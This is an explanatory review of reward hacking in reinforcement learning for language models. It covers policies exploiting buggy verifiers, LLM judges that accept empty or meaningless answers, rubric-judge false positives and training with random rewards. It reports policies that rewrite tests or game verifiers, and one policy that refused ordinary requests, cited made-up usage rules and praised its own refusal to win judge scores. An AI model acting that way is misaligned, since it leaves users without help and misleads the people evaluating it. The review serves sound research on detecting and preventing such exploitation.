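Training multiplies the probability of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. So if the reference model gives the right answer eight times as often as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the trained policy does too.

Real training takes many small steps on parameters that all prompts share, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Suppose that the policy gives the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, that the verifier accepts it on a share $u$ of the prompts, and that the policy's pass rate is $V$ everywhere. Without division by the standard deviation, this answer has an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where it does not. The average is

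$$u(1-V) + (1-u)(-V) = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 50%, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 80% of prompts gets an average push of +0.3. A wrong answer that it accepts on 10% of prompts gets −0.4, so the rejections make the policy less likely to give that answer even on prompts where it would earn a reward. At a pass rate of 90%, the push on the first answer also becomes negative, at −0.1. Prompts where the policy gives the wrong answer more often count for more in these averages.

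The researchers tested this with a very small transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded responses were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all problems had the same one, it averaged 16.0% and ranged from 2% to 56% between runs. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by about 66 points with a shared one. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems with the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

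A developer deciding which verifier errors to fix first should consider more than how many errors each repair removes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the common wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate wrong answers led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points.

The explanation fits Zhang's tests and Khalifa's editable files, but nobody has measured how widely the errors in those studies are shared. In two of Zhang's three models, the error rate stayed flat, whereas the multiplication experiment would suggest a decline. In that experiment, high learning rates amplified even errors that the verifier accepted on only one problem. The experiment also used a fixed string as the shared mistake, while a language model's shared mistake would usually be a way of responding, such as listing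 labels.

### When an exploit pays better than an honest attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison between bluffing and trying to find a bug also explains much of this evidence. If an honest attempt earns the reward with probability $s$ and an exploit with probability $q$, and the policy already produces both, the update favors the exploit on average when $q > s$.

Egashira and colleagues varied $q$ by rewarding their triggers only some of the time. When "python" always earned the reward, both models collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, neither collapsed completely, and Qwen's true reward fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training was almost as good as with an accurate verifier. Once a model had learned enough arithmetic, honest attempts could succeed about 90% of the time on these sums, and so earn more reward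 than an exploit that worked 80% of the time. The same reasoning fits the LeetCode runs, where the first attempts to replace the tests rarely worked and later ones almost always did, while honest solutions remained rare throughout.

A model that earns little reward from honest attempts still won't learn an exploit it never tries. GPT-5 mini at low effort solved only 8% of the hardest train puzzles and never listed the labels. Six of the eight models in the Countdown experiment did not learn to cheat from the reward alone, but two of those six cheated on nearly every problem when they were first fine-tuned on data with a few examples of cheating. Fine-tuning data, a longer search or a more capable model can each make it possible to find an exploit, even if the verifier stays the same.

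A sample of responses from the untrained model can reveal exploits that are already common. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem before training, and the errors in this sample predicted which problems would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Rare exploits are harder to find this way. For 250 problems, such a sample contains 4,000 responses and has about an 82% chance of missing an exploit that appears once in 20,000 responses. A training run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each would produce that exploit about six times, even if the exploit never became more common. If the other three rollouts for the same prompt fail, each of those six gets an advantage of +1.73.

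## What happens when another model gives the reward?

The verifiers in the experiments above are mostly programs, and a developer can look for their weak points by reading the code. A neural network has no list of rules to read, so developers usually find its mistakes only by testing it or when a policy exploits them. They still use neural networks as verifiers because good answers are often too varied for a program to recognize.

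### Four ways to turn a response into a number

A language model can take over the job of an answer matcher. It receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and its verdict of "Yes" or "No" becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while a discriminative verifier gives the verdict at once. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, describe an immediate verdict as the sign of a single difference:

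$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

Here $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$ are the scores the network assigns to the two words as its next output. The reward is 1 if $F$ is negative. Any text that makes $F$ negative therefore earns the full reward, even if it is unrelated to the answer.

A preference model, the kind used in RLHF, needs no reference answer. Its scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two responses usually translate into a predicted preference as follows:

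$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between the two. Only the differences between scores matter, which suits GRPO because it subtracts the group's average. But the scores have no upper limit, so the policy can always get more reward by raising them.

With a rubric, a judge model decides for each written criterion whether it holds for the response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

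$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the response should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Suppose a rubric for explaining opportunity cost gives 5 points for a correct definition, 3 for an example and −2 for confusing the concept with money spent. A response with a correct definition, no example and no confusion scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding an example raises the reward to 1.

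A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It could catch the response that counts 1 as a prime and still reaches 77 through a second mistake. The training program has to combine the step scores, and how it does so affects whether the policy can raise its reward by adding steps. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.2. If the policy adds four empty but harmless steps that score 0.9 each, the mean rises to 0.81, while the minimum stays at 0.2. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method, PURE, that uses the minimum to suppress reward hacking.

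### Benefits and a known risk

A model can recognize right answers that a rule rejects, such as 90° in a geometry problem where the reference answer is 0.5π. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on VerifyBench, a public test with verdicts from human annotators. The rule-based program math-verify judged 67.0% of the responses correctly, compared with 94.5% for a judge model with 7 billion parameters. On a harder version of the test, the figures were 76.0% and 84.4%.

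Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions in medicine or science where a good answer has to be accurate, complete and safe at once. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this use to *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, and to Viswanathan and colleagues, who argued in the same year that checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models. A checklist at least shows a developer which criterion a response failed, unlike a preference score, which gives no reasons. Rubrics can also produce gains outside the training data. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a policy trained with a strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, until the end of the run.

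The main risk is overoptimization, which developers have known about since they began training on preference models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 by treating one evaluator as the gold standard and training a reward model on its preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes their finding that optimizing a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the gold reward. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to its training data, and optimization moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because it had seen policies exploit them.

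### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Overoptimization can also occur when the judge is given the correct answer. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rules and models as verifiers on math problems, first on fixed responses and then as rewards. GPT-4o labeled the 8,000 fixed responses, and two people who checked 200 of the labels almost always agreed with them.

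Gupta and Joshi took their error rates for rule-based math programs from this study. The programs had high precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) but lower recall (the share of right answers that are accepted). Recall averaged 86% but was 78% on Skywork-OR1, a more difficult and varied set of problems. Recall was also lower when the programs checked answers from stronger reasoning models, because these models solve hard problems whose right answers the rules wrongly reject. A rule that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more right answers as the policy improves.

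Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier, in which a model rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects, as in TinyV. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. With a general reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the second verifier, average accuracy on six math benchmarks reached 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for the rule alone. This gain of 3.2 points was measured with a rule-based grader, and it shrank to 2.0 points when GPT-4o graded the benchmarks.

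The researchers fine-tuned the second verifier to give more concise and focused verdicts. They tested several verifiers on answers that the rule had rejected and on prepared fake answers. The last two columns show how often each verifier accepted each of two kinds of fake answer.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Misleading opening | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning model, 1.5B | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
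| The same model after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 90% | 86% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 79% | 62% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate, but the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 training iterations, the training reward rose sharply and no longer matched GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy had started answering with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text. Its accuracy fell, and training collapsed. With the original, less accurate verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts.

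The problem would not have shown up in a shorter run, since the best checkpoint with the fine-tuned verifier still scored 58.1%. The comparison in *Step 3.5 Flash* that favored model-based verifiers stopped at 450 steps, so a similar failure might have appeared only later.

Fine-tuning halved the share of meaningless texts that the verifier accepted, yet the policy ended up using meaningless text. As in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of fakes did not reliably predict what the policy would exploit.

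xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted almost none of the fakes. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that reason first are easier to fool because a response can disrupt their reasoning, for example by claiming that somebody has already checked the answer. This may be part of the explanation, but giving a verdict at once is not enough protection. Zhao and colleagues found that judges that answered only yes or no often accepted empty responses. xVerify's training on about 190,000 examples of verification probably helped too. The main training comparison did not include xVerify, so its resistance to prepared fakes does not show that it would hold up against a policy.

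### Rewards for empty answers

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem of empty responses when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judging each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When tested on 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only the same two-word heading 94.26% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openers. The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct. Genuine attempts to answer would have earned a higher average reward only if the judge had rated more than 90% of them correct.

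The researchers tested how common this weakness is by giving judges ten empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces a solution, to questions from five sets. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate |
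|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 added examples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted empty responses five times as often. This flaw does not show up when agreement is measured on ordinary responses, because an untrained policy rarely gives an empty answer.

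The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. The results of removing the question from the judge's prompt support this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition math. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge may need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

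Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the rate for Llama-3-8B on competition math from 85.6% to 42.5%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school math from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Retraining the judge worked better. The examples added in the last row of the table are the first sentences of worked solutions, which restate the task without solving it and are labeled "No". None of the ten test responses was among them. Training on them made the judge nearly immune and barely changed its agreement with people. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the earlier fine-tuning on ordinary verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, so a judge can apparently learn from a teacher's verdicts without copying the teacher's worst weakness.

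Li and colleagues tested a retrained judge during reinforcement learning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 500 competition problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run produced 8,000 responses and counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. For the retrained judge, they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and half were wrong responses, including short strings that had fooled judges before.

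| Result over ten runs | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Mean number of wrong responses accepted | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted responses that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |

On grade-school math, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong responses that the original judge accepted were empty. Retraining cut the number of accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74, even though the retraining examples targeted other strings. With the retrained judge, responses still became very short in two of the ten competition-math runs.

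A stronger policy exploited the original judge less. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 accepted wrong responses, all below the threshold for collapse. This fits the idea that exploitation depends on how much reward an exploit earns compared with an honest attempt, since a stronger policy earns more reward by solving the problems.

The results for general-verifier show that a verifier can do well on a fixed test and still fail as a reward in training. In Li and colleagues' tests, short misleading strings, including the ten empty responses from Zhao and colleagues, fooled it less than 4% of the time. But when they used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy gave unfinished solutions without an answer, and the verifier made up an answer and approved it. Fixed tests of general-verifier also gave conflicting results, since Zhao and colleagues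 had found that it accepted a blank response to 66.8% of competition problems. The two groups may have prompted it or interpreted its verdicts differently.

### Rubrics: wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's verdicts. Every 25 iterations, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

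| Training judge | Medical: rejected share of new credits | Science: rejected share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares are much higher than one would expect from an ordinary audit of the judge's verdicts. On the untrained policy's medical responses, the panel judged only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to be false positives. Training reinforces whatever the judge credits, including its mistakes, so false positives make up a larger share of the newly credited responses than of all the judge's verdicts.

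With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as a definition where the rubric required a definition and an example. In another 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have led the judge to make more of the mistakes it already made rather than new kinds of mistakes.

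The panel is too expensive for many projects, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely these responses became when they removed the rubric from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had read the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, close to the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward showed no such warning sign.

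Accurate verdicts did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original policy's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

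The structure of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. In the opportunity cost example, a response that meets all three criteria and then adds two false paragraphs about interest rates still earns the full reward. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs but not every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. Responses grew longer during training and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would prevent the decline.

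The stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Better verdicts helped with both failures but eliminated neither. Most of the evidence for both comes from other language models, which may miss the same errors as the judges they check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger judge from another model family, warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

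In these experiments, the judge has several weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one the policy exploited first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the judge, as Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic verifier. This lets them identify when exploitation begins. They also examine separately how easily a policy discovers a bias and how much it can gain from it.

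### Judges that reason

A judge that thinks before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests without reference answers. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first imitated the gold judge's reasoning and then practiced with a reward for accurate scores:

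$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

$s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the prediction, so a judge that was off by three points received a reward of 0.89. A score with an invalid format received −1, and the judges mainly learned to avoid formatting errors in this second stage.

After this training, both kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally on fixed responses, but the policies trained with them were very different. When the judge scored responses without reasoning, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall, as in Gao and colleagues' work. This happened even with a judge of 14 billion parameters. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters earned very high scores from the gold judge.

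The policy earned those scores by deceiving the gold judge as well. It refused requests, cited made-up usage rules, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. This strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, the default judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark. On creative writing, the policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models. The judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative responses, which the researchers had added after seeing such behavior in early experiments.

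The reasoning judges needed access to the gold judge's reasoning to produce these high scores. Those that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone were less effective. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not help enough. One explanation is that imitating the reasoning taught the small judges to evaluate more like the gold judge, including its weaknesses. The policy then found responses that both judges scored too highly. A second judge can therefore miss an exploit, even if that judge is much larger and was never used directly in training.

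Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy, and a full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Scores for individual steps

Process reward models are meant to give a more detailed signal, but current ones seem to respond more reliably to fluent writing than to sound logic. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested leading models and found that superficial changes in style altered their scores by less than 0.1. But the models were inconsistent at detecting deliberately corrupted reasoning, and different models missed different kinds of error.

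The paper then used process rewards to train policies on AIME problems. The policies earned a reward above 0.9, close to the maximum, while their accuracy stayed below 4%. The reward model failed because it scored the reasoning as nearly perfect when almost every answer was wrong. Low accuracy alone would be weak evidence of this, since AIME is hard and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in Huang and colleagues' study solved only 0.3% of the 2024 problems.

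The paper attributes 43% of the reward gains to stylistic shortcuts. This is compatible with the small effect of style in the first test, which used changes that researchers had chosen in advance. During training, the policy can combine many small changes and keep those that raise the score.

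## Can training work with a reward that does not check the answer?

A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its Youden's J is zero. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that such a reward leaves accuracy unchanged on average, and their own runs came close to this prediction. But on one widely used math model, random rewards produced most of the gain that correct rewards did.

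### Five rewards for one math model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model specialized in math, with five different rewards. Each run lasted 300 steps and used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 points |
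| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect label | Matching a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random, format and incorrect-label rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, the effect depended on the test. Random rewards raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

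Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more, even with random rewards. The researchers got part of the same gain without training by making the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

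Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen math models, but it made two other models collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task. The effects differed because the reward made responses with code more common, and these were more often right in the Qwen experiments but usually wrong in the arithmetic task.

The coding habit does not explain all the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500. Incorrect labels may help because many are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. Some of the labels may also have been right, since Zhu and Kang found correct answers in another set that had been labeled wrong.

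### How clipping can give noise a direction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalizes answers that score below average. With random rewards, if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are right too, and their effects cancel. The share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues looked for what moves the policy in a consistent direction in GRPO's clip, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

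They sampled 1,024 rollouts at a time and updated the model after every 128. By the later updates, the policy already differed from the one that had written the rollouts. For each token, the clip compares the two:

$$R = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{sampled}}(\text{token})}$$

With a limit of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once $R$ is above 1.2. A rollout with a negative advantage stops lowering it once $R$ is below 0.8. Random rewards make the positive and negative advantages balance, which leaves the following average effects:

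| Ratio $R$ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None | Upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers the probability | Downward |

The clip therefore tends to bring a token's probability back when it has drifted too far, but it affects common and rare tokens differently. If a token had a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the clip never corrects this token downward. If a token had a probability of 0.02, its allowed range is 0.016 to 0.024, and a chance rise to 0.03 leads to a downward correction. Likely tokens can keep their chance gains while unlikely ones lose them, so a model that usually writes Python would write it more and more.

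When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, or made only one update per batch so that $R$ stayed at 1, random rewards gave no reliable gain. Unclipped runs varied greatly, and some did well by chance. In the first version of the paper, they offered clipping as a conjectured explanation and left the exact mechanism to future work. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation.

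Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and clipping could make accuracy decline. The clip was active on at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction, but this is weaker evidence than the runs because it ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped update averages out over many steps, while a small correction that always points the same way adds up. Still, if models improve without the clip, the clip cannot be the only cause of the improvement.

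### Memorized questions and low baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none and answered 2.0% correctly.

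The researchers then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorized. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's math ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorization rather than strong math ability.

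The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is convincing, but this second step is less certain. Besides being new, the problems are long calculations whose answers can have ten or more decimal places, so a habit that helps on competition problems like those in MATH-500 may not help on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers involved in retrieving memorized answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model can also go from wrong to right because it starts to write code or puts its answer in the box, so the definition assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

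Part of the gain may reflect only a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed layout for requests, sharply lowers the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. The trained model's score roughly matches the untrained model's score without the template. Shao's team reports in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

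### Do stronger models gain for another reason?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They trained a Llama model that another developer had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew out of control and accuracy fell. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it may also have seen the test problems. The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When trained on harder problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while two stronger models improved early in training.

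To explain this, they calculate how much of the correct signal a random reward destroys. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are right, accurate rewards would give the right ones a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The expected loss from random rewards is also $n(G-n)/G$. With 12 right rollouts out of 16, both values are 3, and with 15 they are 0.94. Chen and colleagues note that the loss shrinks as a strong model improves. But the signal from accurate rewards shrinks by the same amount, so the expected remaining signal is zero in every case. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises. It is also symmetric, so the loss is the same for 4 right rollouts as for 12.

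The experiments don't rule out memorization either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this issue by using newly generated grade-school problems. They also used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of general pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on better and more task-focused data. The researchers trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

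| Rollouts from | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on the share of right answers among the rollouts. That share was the same for both models, but the later model gained more, so something about the model itself matters.

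In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random questions had no content, so the model cannot have learned to solve them. It may have learned to respond to the instruction in a way it could already manage but rarely used. Mao and colleagues also say the gain could come from something as superficial as a better way of choosing the next token.

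One proposal is to use random-reward training to probe what a model could achieve with further training. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. At the first checkpoint of the next stage, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. The probe can distinguish models with similar test scores, but it is very noisy. Four of the eight runs account for most of the 26.8-point average. Across the twelve checkpoints of that stage, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The best runs are also a poor guide for a developer without an answer key, who could not identify them.

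Memorization cannot explain gains on newly generated problems, and clipping does not explain the gains Chen and colleagues got without it. Nobody has shown which mechanism explains these gains, or how much each mechanism contributes to gains on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Shao and colleagues' practical recommendation is less controversial. They suggest testing a new reward on several model families and comparing it with random and format rewards. For example, training on a single problem with a correct label raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, a large gain over the untrained model but only 4.6 points more than the gain from random rewards.

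### Rewarding only format and length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, deliberately built a reward that never looks at whether the answer is right. A response gets 1 point if its answer is in the right place and a program can read it as mathematics. It gets up to 1 more for its length. If $x$ is the length as a share of the maximum and $p$ is the preferred share, the length term is

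$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

With $p$ at 0.5 and a maximum of 3,072 tokens, a well-formatted response of 1,536 tokens earns the full 2 points, even if its answer is wrong. A well-formatted response of 768 tokens earns 1.75, and one that uses all 3,072 tokens earns 0. A badly formatted response earns at most 0. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

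| Model | Before | Correct-answer reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with further math training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding format and length together worked better than rewarding correct answers. The 3.8-point lead is not strong evidence, because more than half of it comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME. Xin and colleagues also report that their method reaches more than 90% of the performance of correct-answer training on every model, but this compares final scores, which include what the models could do before training. Without an answer key, the method still achieved 78% of the improvement from correct-answer training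 for the largest Qwen model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mathstral.

In the first 15 steps, training on format alone improved the models about as much as training on correct answers and produced about 85% of the total improvement, but it then leveled off. In those early steps, the models learned to write shorter, tidier solutions that ended with a readable answer. A comparison of rewards that stops after a few steps may therefore measure only how much each reward improves presentation. On the Llama and Mathstral models, training on format alone achieved only about half the gain of training on correct answers, so the 85% figure may not hold beyond Qwen.

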